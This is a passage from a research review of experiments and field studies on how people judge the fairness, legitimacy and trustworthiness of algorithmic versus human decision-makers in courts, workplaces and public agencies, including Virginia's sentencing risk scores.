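Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, used this method to study managers. Each of 228 Americans read about one of four tasks. Two seemed mechanical: telling a factory worker which machine part to check, and calling a café worker in at short notice for a busy afternoon. The other two seemed to need human skills: picking job applicants for interview, and evaluating a call-centre worker from the content and tone of past calls. The average ratings were:

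| Task | Fairness: human | Fairness: algorithm | Trust: human | Trust: algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning maintenance work | 6.2 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| Scheduling shifts | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Picking applicants | 5.8 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Evaluating calls | 6.1 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

Participants thought a human manager would be fairer than an algorithm at hiring and evaluating people. Lee had expected the opposite, because these tasks give a human manager more room for bias. Many participants wrote that an algorithm would lack intuition, search for keywords or misjudge a tone of voice. They considered the human manager fair largely because these tasks were part of the manager's job. On the factory task, they rated the two similarly but for different reasons, citing the manager's authority and the algorithm's efficiency and lack of bias.

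The small gaps on the mechanical tasks could be due to chance. But with only about 28 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a real gap of half a point, roughly the size that larger studies of courts later found. The participants were also judging the software of 2016. Someone who has since used a chatbot that can detect sarcasm may be less sure that a computer cannot evaluate a phone call.

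### A camera, a bail decision and a prison sentence

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked whether people consider an algorithmic judge less fair than a human one, and whether better procedures could make up the difference. They gave 1,710 Americans a story in which a decision goes against John Smith, aged 25. In one version, an arbitrator refuses him a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on the lens. In another, a court denies him bail after the police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he gets the maximum sentence for manslaughter, 15 years, after he waves a gun at a bank teller, who dies of a heart attack.

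Besides the case and the decision-maker, the researchers varied whether John had a hearing and whether the decision-maker's reasoning was interpretable. In a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. According to the text, this allowed the algorithm to evaluate his credibility and emotions. The reasoning was either a flowchart that anyone could retrace or too complex to describe simply. The researchers described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. In the bail case, for example, both could predict "to a very high degree of accuracy" whether John would flee or reoffend.

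On average, people rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's on the seven-point scale. A hearing and an interpretable decision each raised ratings by about 0.3 points. In a second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail case, the gap between algorithm and human was 0.58 points, and both effects were again about 0.3 points.

The gap was 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the prison sentence. These gaps differ so little that the increase with higher stakes could be due to chance. The case made a much bigger difference than whether a human or an algorithm decided it. People gave the algorithm that sentenced John to 15 years an average of 4.4, and the human arbitrator who refused his refund 3.6. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust arbitration. John is also an innocent customer in one story and a guilty robber in the other,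 so people may have rated the procedure partly by whether they thought he deserved to lose.

### What a hearing can offset

A hearing raised fairness ratings about as much for the human judge as for the algorithm, and so did an interpretable decision. The gap therefore stayed roughly the same when both used the same procedures. But an algorithm with a hearing and an interpretable decision seemed no less fair than a human judge with neither. We would expect this if each procedure adds about 0.3 points and the gap is just under 0.6. Chen and colleagues call this algorithmic offsetting.

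Offsetting is most relevant where human officials decide from paperwork and explain little, as a busy benefits office might. If software made it affordable to hear every claimant, people might think the new procedure is as fair as the old one. The result gives much less support for replacing a judge who already hears both sides and explains the ruling.

The participants evidently did not think a hearing before a machine was pointless, though there was reason to doubt that it would help. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller held that adjudication depends on people's chance to present proofs and reasoned arguments, which would be pointless if the judge could not respond to reasons. However, the participants had just read that the algorithm could evaluate John's credibility and emotions, which a real defendant might not believe.

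To find out why people rated the algorithm lower, the researchers also asked how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had been able to voice his arguments. They then estimated how much of the gap in the bail experiment each belief accounted for:

| Belief about the decision-maker | Share of the gap |
|---|---|
| How often it decides correctly | 29% |
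| Whether it considered all the relevant facts | 27% |
| Whether it understood John's perspective | 12% |
| Whether John felt he had a voice | 2% |

Voice's tiny share is surprising because theories of procedural justice give it a central place. If the estimates are right, people object to machine judges mainly because they expect worse decisions, and they should object less as evidence of accuracy builds up. *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* is consistent with this. Its participants preferred human decision-makers on average, but the preference came mostly from those who believed humans perform better. They showed no sign of caring more about fairness when the decision-maker was an algorithm.

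These estimates have the same weakness as Cao and colleagues' third experiment, because the researchers measured people's beliefs instead of varying them. A general dislike of machine judges could therefore look like doubt about their accuracy. One reason to suspect this is that people thought the algorithm was less accurate than the judge, even though the text had described it as highly accurate.

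### An imaginary divorce

John Smith's readers were bystanders, but in *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues (2022) asked 1,822 Americans, in two experiments, to imagine their own divorce. The couple had agreed to separate, and either an experienced local judge or a fully automated system would handle the case. The researchers measured trust by averaging ratings of how fair, unbiased, trustworthy and predictable the judge was, so their measure is closer to perceived fairness than to the expectation of help that Lee and See call trust. On a nine-point scale, the human judge averaged about 6.6 and the algorithm about 5.7.

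Some versions added technical complications, such as unequal shares in the property, and others added emotional ones, such as the partner's mental health problems. Participants trusted the algorithm least in the emotional cases, while technical complications made no clear difference. In the larger experiment, both kinds lowered trust in the human judge. This pattern fits Lee's finding that people doubt software on tasks that seem to need human understanding, but the extra loss of trust was small.

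People said they were less likely to submit the case when the judge was an algorithm (an average of about 5.5 on an 11-point scale) than when the judge was human (about 8.3). Relative to how widely answers varied, this gap was about twice as large as the gap in trust. It appeared even though participants expected the algorithm to be faster and cheaper, and it was about the same in simple and emotional cases.

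These answers probably exaggerate how many people would stay away, because turning down an imaginary court has no consequences. A real couple who refused would have to stay married or pay to settle the matter another way. Yalcin and colleagues still have reason to worry about access to justice, since the small, uncontested cases that courts are most likely to automate often involve people without lawyers.

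### How much human involvement people want

Public agencies more often combine people with software than rely on either alone. In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) tested four arrangements on 1,598 Americans. Each participant read about one of them in three settings: police predicting where violent crime will occur, a school choosing students, and an immigration officer deciding where refugees should live. The descriptions did not include any outcomes.

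| Arrangement | Fairness | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A human always analyses the case and also sees the algorithm's analysis | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| A human decides alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A human has the final say but usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| An algorithm decides and no human can override it | 4.64 | 4.83 |

People thought it fairest for a human to use the algorithm as a decision aid, partly because they expected this to be most accurate. They liked the algorithm least when it decided alone, but its average rating was still above the scale's midpoint of 4, so people don't necessarily consider a machine unfair just because they rank it last.

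Beliefs about accuracy did not explain why people disliked the algorithm deciding alone. These participants expected the algorithm to be about as accurate as the human, so their beliefs about accuracy could explain little of the dislike. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict Chen and colleagues, although it seems to. Participants had also read that no human could override the algorithm's decision, and people who believe that a machine is usually right may still want somebody to be able to step in when it is wrong.

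The most troubling result is that people rated decisions by a human who usually relies on the algorithm alone about as fair as decisions in which a human does all the work. European data protection law also relies on human involvement, in principle giving people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions. An agency might therefore satisfy the public by employing an official who seldom examines a case, but good fairness ratings are not evidence that the official would catch the machine's mistakes.

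Human involvement mattered in a similar way when the decision was political. Starke and Lünich, in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, asked 572 people about ways of setting the European Union's annual budget. Politicians decided alone, an AI decided alone, or politicians chose from the AI's suggestions. The researchers divided perceived legitimacy into three parts:

- Input legitimacy is how far decisions respond to citizens, for example through elections.
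- Throughput legitimacy is the quality of the process that turns citizens' wishes into policy, including its transparency and accountability.
- Output legitimacy is how well the resulting policies work.

People rated politicians deciding alone highest for input legitimacy. For throughput and output legitimacy, they saw no difference between politicians alone and politicians with an AI, although the researchers had expected the AI to lower throughput ratings. They tended to see an AI deciding alone as illegitimate.

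These distinctions suggest that better technology can overcome only some objections to machine decision-makers. If people object to a machine judge because they expect mistakes, evidence of accuracy may win them over. But if they object to an AI drawing up a budget because it wasn't elected, the objection still applies even when the budget is excellent.

### Letters that give reasons

An agency can also try to make an automated decision more acceptable by explaining it. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 people in Germany letters about three applications: a refugee's request to move nearer his sister, a mother's request for a bilingual daycare place, and a student's application for a master's course. Some letters carried an official's signature, and others stated that the decision was fully automated.

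The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. Some gave none, some mentioned only the "applicable regulations", and others set out the general criteria. The most specific letters also explained either why the authority had made its decision or what would have led to a different result. The refused mother, for instance, might read that the daycare centres she had chosen were full, or that she could have had a place if she had considered centres further away.

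The published regression shows how each letter compared with a human's letter that gave no reasons, in points on a seven-point scale:

| Reasons given | Human | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.58 |
| "Applicable regulations" only | +0.40 | −0.28 |
| General criteria | +0.34 | −0.10 |
| What would have changed the result | +0.74 | +0.53 |
| Why the authority decided as it did | +0.82 | +0.64 |

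Specific reasons raised the ratings of automated letters more than those of officials' letters, narrowing the gap to about 0.2 points. The remaining gap could have been due to chance in the student's and the refugee's cases, but it was still clear in the daycare case. People also rated an automated letter with specific reasons as fairer than an official's letter with only general ones. An agency that sends standard refusals could therefore improve its ratings by having its staff explain each decision, without buying any software.

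However, mentioning the "applicable regulations" raised the ratings of both human and automated letters by 0.3 to 0.4 points, even though it gave readers no information about the decision. The researchers also wrote the reasons themselves. It is simple to explain that a daycare centre is full, but a decision by a machine-learning model that combines hundreds of factors may be impossible to explain in a sentence.

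### Explaining a lost court case

In a study from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin, 859 British adults imagined that a court had used AI assistance to rule against them, according to *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

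Explanations raised people's confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and their emotional trust from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 after an explanation of how the AI worked, and to 4.33 after an explanation of the recommendation. These are large changes, but the release's headline that people trust such rulings if somebody explains the AI overstates them. Even with an explanation, emotional trust stayed below the midpoint and people were still inclined to appeal. Everyone imagined a ruling that involved AI, so the results also don't show whether an explanation closes the gap with a judge who doesn't use AI.

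The Dublin researchers found that explanations worked largely by making people feel respected, which accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust. This is compatible with voice explaining so little in the bail experiment, because Chen and colleagues were trying to explain why people rate an algorithm below a human, while the Dublin researchers were trying to explain why people prefer an explained ruling to an unexplained one. People can care a great deal about respect without believing that human judges show much more of it.

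A court might welcome explanations that lead to fewer appeals, and an explanation does good if it persuades someone to drop a hopeless case. But courts correct their mistakes through appeals, so an explanation that makes a wrong ruling sound reasonable may lead the loser to give up a case that deserved a second hearing.

### Notices, impact statements and appeals

The possibility of an appeal can make an algorithm's decision more acceptable. *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) reports nine surveys about decisions that companies make with algorithms. The surveys used factorial vignettes, which vary several features of a story at once so that researchers can compare how much each one matters. The features included the importance of the decision, the data behind it, the company's safeguards, and whether the outcome was good or bad.

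Notifying people about the algorithm generally did not make its decisions seem more legitimate. Neither did an impact statement, which assesses a system's likely effects. A right of appeal did help when the outcome was bad.

The likely reason is that people can't use the information in a notice. They learn that an algorithm will judge them, but not whether it has judged them correctly or what to do if it hasn't. A rejected applicant wants to know about their own application, which an impact statement about the whole system doesn't cover. This would also explain why specific reasons in the German letters improved ratings much more than general criteria did.

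Notices may still be worth requiring even if they don't win a company approval. As Caroline Selman pointed out, people have to know about a machine's part in a decision before they can challenge it.

The factors the algorithm used mattered more than these safeguards. When it used race, or something arbitrary such as the day of the week, neither a good outcome nor an appeal could make up for it. Martin and Waldman conclude that companies would improve their perceived legitimacy more by testing for such factors than by writing better notices. They also found that people considered algorithms less legitimate for more important decisions, but the evidence on this is mixed. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite research by Theo Araujo and colleagues in which people thought algorithms were fairer than humans when the consequences were severe.

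### When the machine seems fairer

People may prefer a machine when they have reason to suspect the human of bias. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe an experiment by Miller and Keiser in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that Black people were underrepresented in the local force. In another study they cite, by Frank Marcinkowski and colleagues, students thought an algorithm was fairer and less biased than a university admissions committee.

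The outcome also affects how people judge a decision. Martin and Waldman found that people see an algorithm's decision as more legitimate when the outcome is good. They compared good outcomes with bad ones, so their finding doesn't show that people who do well prefer an algorithm to a human. In six experiments with 2,794 people, Choi and Chao (2024) found in *For Me or Against Me?* that an unfavourable decision seemed fairer and provoked a less negative reaction when it came from an AI than when it came from a human.

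Choi and Chao argue that people who get what they want seldom ask how the decision was made, while people who lose look for signs of bias. They think of an AI as unemotional, so they are less likely to suspect it of acting on its feelings. Choi and Chao's argument resembles Brockner and Wiesenfeld's that procedures matter more to people when the outcome is bad.

The result is hard to reconcile with the court experiments, where people thought the human judge fairer even though John Smith lost every time. The reason may be that people suspect some humans more than others. In the first of Choi and Chao's experiments, students imagined being an intern in a workplace dispute that either a human resources manager or an AI would settle. A manager who works with both sides might have a favourite, whereas John's judge was an expert with no apparent connection to him. An office worker could therefore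 welcome an AI in a quarrel with a colleague and still want a human judge in court.

The machine's advantage also depends on people believing that it is impartial. In Choi and Chao's research, reminding people that AI can be biased reduced this advantage. They also cite a study in which people who expected discrimination preferred to be evaluated by an algorithm, but lost that preference when they found out that such algorithms learn from past human judgments. An agency that advertised its software as neutral might therefore win the trust of people who expect discrimination, who would have the most to lose if the claim were false.

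### Less anger at biased software

People may also forgive a machine more easily when it does discriminate. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues compared reactions to sexist hiring decisions by human resources staff and by an AI. *Understanding the Impact of Algorithmic Discrimination on Unethical Consumer Behavior* summarises this line of research as showing that people were less angry when the algorithm discriminated than when a person did. This is plausibly because prejudiced motives make people angry, and they don't think software has motives.

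People can strongly disapprove of a biased algorithm and still be angrier at a biased manager, so this result is consistent with the finding that people see an algorithm as illegitimate when it uses race. Martin and Waldman compared algorithms that used race with algorithms that did not, while Bigman and colleagues compared an algorithm with people.

A woman denied a job through discrimination loses as much whether a program or a manager rejects her. A biased program can also affect applicants at every company that uses it, while a prejudiced manager affects one office. If anger leads people to complain or sue, software that provokes less anger could discriminate for longer before anyone stops it. Public outrage is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a system does.

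### What ratings of imagined cases leave out

Vignettes let researchers study procedures that don't yet exist and change one feature at a time. Lee also argues that people's behaviour in such experiments has matched their behaviour in real life, and that stories about a third person encourage honest answers. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked participants whether they would want a procedure for decisions about themselves and for decisions about the public, and the answers hardly differed. This gives some support for using bystanders, although these participants only imagined that a decision affected them.

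Most of the evidence comes from Americans who take surveys online. Yalcin and colleagues warn that an algorithmic judge might be rated more highly in a country where people distrust the courts. Some of the ratings are also dated. Chen and colleagues collected theirs in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT came out. People who now talk to chatbots every day may find it easier to imagine a hearing before a machine, and may better understand how it could go wrong.

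Participants in these experiments also never dealt with the machine. They read one sentence about its accuracy or a short description of a hearing, and mostly had to accept what they read. A real defendant would find out whether the system could process their accent, whether its questions made sense and whether it took account of their main point. The 0.3-point benefit came from the promise of a hearing, and an actual hearing could have a larger or smaller benefit.

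The stories also usually leave out the alternative to the machine, which in many places is waiting months for an overworked human. Participants in a study by Yalcin and colleagues recognised that an algorithm would be faster, but they were not waiting for a decision themselves.

Finally, none of these vignette experiments observed whether people complied with a machine's ruling, so a government can't use the fairness ratings to predict how many people will obey. Chen and colleagues warn that machine judges could weaken compliance with the law, citing Tyler's work linking perceived fairness to obedience, but Tyler studied human police and courts. A half-point gap in fairness ratings might mean that many people would defy an algorithmic judge, or that nearly everyone would complain but obey.

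## Experiments in which a machine decides over people's money

Someone who rates a machine judge three out of seven for fairness would lose nothing by choosing six instead. Economists are wary of answers that have no consequences for the person giving them, so they pay participants according to what happens in the experiment. According to the economist Vernon Smith's induced value theory, large enough payments outweigh participants' other motives. In these experiments, participants risk their earnings when they choose a machine to divide the money, and risk a penalty when they break a rule that a machine enforces.

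Paoli (2026), in *Human Oversight of AI Redistributive Decisions*, plans an experiment in which a human or an AI decides whether to give $4 to one of two workers or $2 to each. A reviewer must give up 30 cents to reverse the decision. In an earlier study with a similar design, Paoli found that reviewers dividing other people's money were no more likely to overrule an AI than a human.

### Choosing who divides the earnings

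*Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) studied people who are subject to others' decisions. In its online experiment, 192 people, nearly all students, earned tokens in three ways. A coin toss rewarded luck, counting zeros in a grid against the clock rewarded effort, and a puzzle from an intelligence test rewarded talent. Each type of token was worth between one and six cents, but participants learned the rates only at the end, so they had reason to care about all three.

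The researchers then put participants in pairs and showed them both partners' tokens. Each partner chose whether a human or an algorithm would redistribute the tokens, and if they disagreed, one partner's choice was picked at random. The decision-maker could leave the tokens from a task as they were, split them evenly or give them all to one partner. There was no correct answer. One person might split everything, while another might split only the tokens from the coin toss, because nobody had earned those.

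The human decision-maker was another participant, who was paid a flat €10 and told to "make a fair decision". To build the algorithm, the researchers asked 506 people in Britain and Germany what would be fair, and programmed it to give each answer as often as they had. For example, when one partner had 100 tokens from effort and the other had none, 76 per cent of those surveyed left the tokens alone and 22 per cent split them, so the algorithm made those choices with the same probabilities. Participants knew that the algorithm used a survey of several hundred people, but not how.

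Participants chose the algorithm over the human decision-maker 63 per cent of the time. Chugunova and Luhan had expected most people to prefer a human for a moral decision, unless they feared that the human was biased. To create that fear, they asked everyone to pick a favourite from two paintings, a trivial choice that can make people favour others with the same taste. They then told some pairs which painting each of them and the human decision-maker had picked. Participants in these pairs chose the algorithm 64 per cent of the time, and this hardly varied with whether the human shared the participant's taste or the partner's.

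Fear of bias therefore doesn't explain the preference, at least when the bias is about paintings. Race might have mattered more, as it did when Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer. But participants noticed that favouritism was possible. Those who knew about the paintings later rated the decisions about a third of a point lower for both fairness and satisfaction, though the human decision-makers showed no sign of favouring anyone.

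Some participants may have preferred the algorithm because it drew on hundreds of opinions, while the human was a single stranger. Chugunova and Luhan doubt that participants were avoiding the risk of one person's odd judgment, because those who disliked risk were no more likely to choose the algorithm. But someone can think a broad survey is a better guide to fairness without being especially cautious. The experiment can't separate a preference for machines from a preference for majority opinion because it didn't compare the algorithm with a panel of humans.

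People who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were more likely to choose the human decision-maker. Any who hoped a human would let them keep their earnings were probably mistaken, because the humans split tokens evenly more often than the algorithm did.

### Satisfaction with the decision

Each participant took part in six pairs and saw the results only after making all six choices. They then rated how fair each decision was and how happy they were with it, on seven-point scales. After allowing for how the tokens had been divided, Chugunova and Luhan found that the same person rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher than machine decisions on both scales.

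The fairness difference fell to between 0.12 and 0.14 points, and could have been due to chance, in analyses that also compared different people with one another. In an earlier version of the paper, Chugunova and Luhan (2022) concluded that people thought the decisions equally fair but were less satisfied with the algorithm's.

Inconsistency had a much larger effect. The algorithm decided on each type of token separately, so it could split the tokens earned through effort but let the winner of the coin toss keep everything. No common principle of fairness supports that combination. About 13 per cent of the algorithm's decisions were inconsistent in this way, compared with 3 per cent of the humans'. Participants rated such decisions about 1.4 points less fair, whether a human or the algorithm had made them. They were much more tolerant of decisions that followed a principle other than their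 own.

The quarter-point difference does not include the effect of this inconsistency. At the published rates, the algorithm's extra inconsistent decisions would lower its average fairness rating by about another 0.14 points. A programmer could remove that part of the gap by making the algorithm apply one principle to all the tokens.

People were no happier with a decision when it came from the kind of decision-maker they had chosen. Another 134 participants were given no choice, which did not affect their ratings either. An agency that let claimants choose between software and an official might therefore find that most picked the software but were no happier with the decisions as a result.

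Chugunova and Luhan's participants could prefer the algorithm in advance and like its decisions less afterwards without contradicting themselves, because they chose based on what they expected but rated a particular division of their money. They also had to choose one or the other, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one. They saw no results until the end, so the experiment does not show whether experience would have put them off the algorithm, as it put Dietvorst and colleagues' participants off their model.

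### Punishment by a person or a computer

*Judged by Robots* (Locci and Massoni, 2025) gave participants a rule they could break, whereas Chugunova and Luhan's participants could not break a rule or refuse a decision. Locci and Massoni used a public good game, in which everyone benefits from a shared project whether or not they have paid for it. In each of 20 rounds, four people had 200 points each and decided how many to contribute. Every point contributed paid half a point to each of the four, so the group received two points in total but the contributor lost half a point.

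The rule was to contribute all 200. Anyone who gave less had to accept a penalty and could choose whether it came from a computer or from a fifth participant, who acted as judge. There were three versions of the game:

- With a fixed penalty, the judge and the computer both had to follow a table that participants could see. In the example in the instructions, somebody who contributed 100 points lost 95.
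- With two possible penalties, the same person would lose either 95 or 150 points. The judge chose between them, while the computer picked one at random.
- With an undisclosed penalty, participants knew only that they would lose some points.

Under the fixed table, a participant who broke the rule by withholding 100 points gained 50 and lost 95, a net loss of 45 points. That was worth about €1.67 if the round counted, but only one of the 20 rounds did.

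Average contributions were about 166 points with the fixed penalty, 159 with two possible penalties and 160 with the undisclosed one, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The versions differed more in how often people broke the rule. After allowing for characteristics such as age and attitude to risk, participants were 18 percentage points more likely to contribute less than 200 when they knew the two possible penalties than when they knew neither. The rate was also 11 points higher with the fixed penalty than with the undisclosed one, but this difference could have been due to chance. Participants who weren't told the penalties may have imagined worse ones than those in the tables.

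These figures don't show whether people obey a computer less than a person, because all three versions offered both and participants decided how much to contribute before they chose who would punish them. The versions differed in what people knew about the penalty and how much freedom the judge had.

When the penalty was uncertain, people who had broken the rule badly preferred the computer to a judge. They may have expected a judge to be harsh, whereas the computer gave every offender the same even chance of the lighter penalty. The judges were usually reluctant to let the computer decide, though less so when they had no control over the penalty.

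Participants generally thought the computer's penalties were as fair as the judge's. But when a judge could choose between two penalties and picked the lighter one, people rated it as fairer than the same penalty drawn at random by the computer. When a fixed table set the penalty, so that the judge had no chance to be merciful, there was no clear difference. This gives some support to Chugunova and Luhan's suggestion that people prefer human decisions because humans have intentions, since only the judge could have meant the lighter penalty as a kindness.

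### Lying to a human or machine auditor

To find out whether people break rules more when a machine enforces them, researchers have to choose at random who faces the machine. Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, did this with 170 students at Paderborn University in Germany. Each student privately drew a numbered card and reported the number. One student in each session won €15 times the number they reported, up to €90, and everyone else got €7.50.

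Students knew the cards ran from 1 to 6, but not that 95 of the 100 cards were twos. The researchers could therefore be almost sure that anyone who reported a higher number was lying, and they counted the remaining cards after each session to verify this. Higher reports were more likely to trigger a check, and bigger lies were more likely to bring a penalty. Lying still paid on average. A winner who had drawn a two would get €30 for reporting it honestly, while reporting a six gave a 60 per cent chance of €90 and a 40 per cent chance of €15, an average of €60.

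The experimenter carried out the check for some students, and an algorithm did it for others. Two of the four groups knew the rules of the check, and the other two knew only that a human or a machine would decide whether to look at the card and reduce the prize.

| Auditor | Honest | Lied, but reported less than six | Reported a six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, known rules | 52% | 35% | 13% |
| Machine, known rules | 51% | 39% | 10% |
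| Human, undisclosed rules | 60% | 19% | 21% |
| Machine, undisclosed rules | 42% | 11% | 47% |

Who checked made almost no difference when students knew the rules. When they did not, those checked by the machine were more than twice as likely to claim the maximum. The share who lied did not differ reliably between the groups, so the clearest effect was on the size of the lies. Few claimants know how a benefits agency's fraud model flags requests, so their position is more like that of the students who did not know the rules.

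Protte and Mir Djawadi suggest that people worry less about looking dishonest to a machine, and that lying to one under unclear rules can feel more like gambling than cheating. The students thought a human would make more mistakes than a machine, so if they had cared only about getting caught, they should have lied more to the human. But the researchers did not measure embarrassment directly. In the machine groups, a human also looked at the card, which may have reduced the difference. The size of the difference is also uncertain because each group had only about 40 students.

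Protte and Mir Djawadi showed that people can behave worse towards a machine. But they did not ask participants how fair the auditors seemed, so their result is not evidence that perceived unfairness was the cause.

### From fairness to compliance

Chen and colleagues feared that people would comply less with a machine they consider less fair. The experiments by Chugunova and Luhan and by Locci and Massoni do not show this. In Chugunova and Luhan's experiment, participants rated the algorithm as slightly less fair but could not disobey it. In Locci and Massoni's, participants could break the rule, but the researchers did not assign some to a computer and others to a judge, and fairness ratings differed mainly when a judge was lenient.

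In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) asked 382 players of the video game Minecraft to make an iron pickaxe in each of three ten-minute rounds. A human or AI manager rated each attempt, and the rating earned the player nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents. Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round. An AI that applied rules devised by humans paid an average of 18 cents, and another, trained on people's assessments of gameplay videos, paid 11.

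Players rated the rule-based AI about as fair as the human managers and stayed about as motivated, although it paid them roughly 40 per cent less. They rated the harsher AI less fair and lost some motivation. Players who felt fairly treated in one round also tended to be more motivated in the next. The compliance argument depends on this link, but players reported their own motivation, which is not a measure of their output or obedience. The researchers also did not vary fairness separately from pay, so some players may have lost motivation because they had earned less.

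Dong and colleagues think that people react less emotionally to a poor rating from a machine because they don't see it as disrespectful. If so, a high fairness rating for a machine can be bad for workers, who may accept a pay cut from software even when they have good reason to resist it and would have challenged the same cut from a manager.

A direct test would make the same machine's procedure seem fairer to some people than to others, keep the penalties and the chance of getting caught the same, and count how many people in each group broke its rules. Even then, the stakes would probably be small. Chugunova and Luhan's participants earned an average of €8.72 for 45 minutes, and Protte and Mir Djawadi's €90 prize went to only one person per session. A student may not bother to resist an unfair division of a few euros, and may break a rule out of curiosity when the penalty is that small.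 A family that could lose its rent money has much stronger reasons both to object and to obey.

One-off decisions also leave no time for resentment to build up or for people to learn the consequences of disobedience. In Locci and Massoni's game, the chance that a participant broke the rule fell by about 1.3 percentage points with each round, so a one-round experiment would have overestimated how often people broke it in later rounds. The groups changed every round and the game ended after 20 rounds, whereas a benefits claimant may deal with the same system for years.

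## Studies of officials and professionals using real systems

Officials who run a benefits system work with it for years. They know the work, may have to answer for their mistakes, and make decisions that change people's lives. Records of how they use a machine's output therefore avoid many of the doubts about experiments in which students play for a few euros. But researchers who work from records usually can't choose at random who sees a score. If officials act more severely when a score is high, they may be following the score or reacting to the same facts that produced it. To separate the two, researchers look for a rule or an accident that changed the machine's output but left the cases much the same.

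Records also often don't show which decision was right. When a judge jails a defendant, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released.

### A cut-off in Virginia

In 1994 the US state of Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, it aimed to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, and developed a risk score to select them. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied what happened after courts across the state adopted the score in 2002 for people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud.

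A probation officer or prosecutor adds up points for things like age, employment and criminal record. Being under 30 adds 13 points, while having been behind bars five or more times as an adult adds only nine. If the total is below a cut-off, a ticked box on the judge's paperwork recommends an alternative punishment, such as probation, but the judge can ignore the recommendation.

Defendants just below the cut-off are much like those just above it, except for the recommendation they receive. Stevenson and Doleac compared the two groups, using a method called regression discontinuity. The method would fail if officials adjusted the points to get the recommendation they wanted, but the researchers found no sudden change at the cut-off in defendants' age, race or recent convictions. Defendants just above the cut-off were six percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences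 were about 23 per cent longer, so the recommendation clearly influenced judges.

Judges followed only 44 per cent of the recommendations for leniency, and were similarly lenient to 16 per cent of defendants who had no recommendation. The 28-point gap probably overstates the tool's influence, because many low-risk defendants would have received leniency anyway. The six-point change at the cut-off is better evidence of influence, though it uses a slightly different measure of leniency that also counts a short jail term instead of prison. Prosecutors also shape these decisions, because most cases end in guilty pleas and prosecutors help to negotiate many of the sentences.

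Stevenson and Doleac used difference-in-differences to estimate whether the tool changed sentencing overall. They measured how sentences changed for defendants who were eligible for a score, then subtracted the change over the same period for defendants who were not. If imprisonment had fallen by five percentage points in both groups, for example, the estimated effect would be zero. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the tool, as they had in the years before.

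Virginia's risk-scoring tool had no net effect on how many nonviolent offenders went to jail or prison. Judges became more lenient with low scorers and harsher with high scorers, although the state had intended only the leniency. The researchers found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. In a survey the researchers cite, about half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the score, while 38 per cent relied mainly on their own experience. One judge compared using the score to going to a psychic.

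### Why judges departed from the score

A judge who overrides a score may have noticed something the score doesn't account for. Stevenson and Doleac tested for this by building their own statistical model of reoffending. If judges were correcting the official score's mistakes, they should have been more lenient with people the second model rated as safer, but they were not. This test can't rule out that judges used information missing from the records, such as a defendant's behaviour in court.

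Judges were, however, more lenient with women, unemployed people and the young. People under 23 were six or seven percentage points more likely to get a lighter punishment than older defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines. The judges probably knew that young people reoffend more often, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because young people are less mature and may deserve less blame. The tool was designed only to predict reconviction, so a judge could accept its prediction and still reject its recommendation.

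Race also mattered. Among defendants whose scores were too high for a recommendation, judges were about three points less likely to be lenient with Black defendants than with white defendants who had similar scores. There was no clear difference among low scorers. The researchers estimated how the tool had changed the gaps between groups in the chance of going to jail or prison, and simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed it:

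| Comparison | Actual change in the gap | Change if judges had always followed the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Under 23 compared with older defendants | +4 points | +15 points |
| Black compared with white defendants | No clear change | +3.7 points |

Judges' discretion therefore protected young defendants from most of the tool's effect. The simulated increase for Black defendants is less certain. When the researchers assumed that some low scorers would get short jail terms instead of none, the increase shrank and could have been due to chance. Among judges whose decisions changed most at the cut-off, racial gaps did widen after the tool arrived, partly because Black defendants had higher scores on average and partly because these judges were harsher with Black defendants than with white defendants who had the same score.

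### Recommendations as cover

Virginia introduced another score for sex offenders. This score could only raise the maximum sentence that the guidelines recommended, and judges gave longer sentences to people just above its first cut-off, as the state intended. Yet after the state adopted the score, people convicted of rape became about five percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences fell by about 24 per cent.

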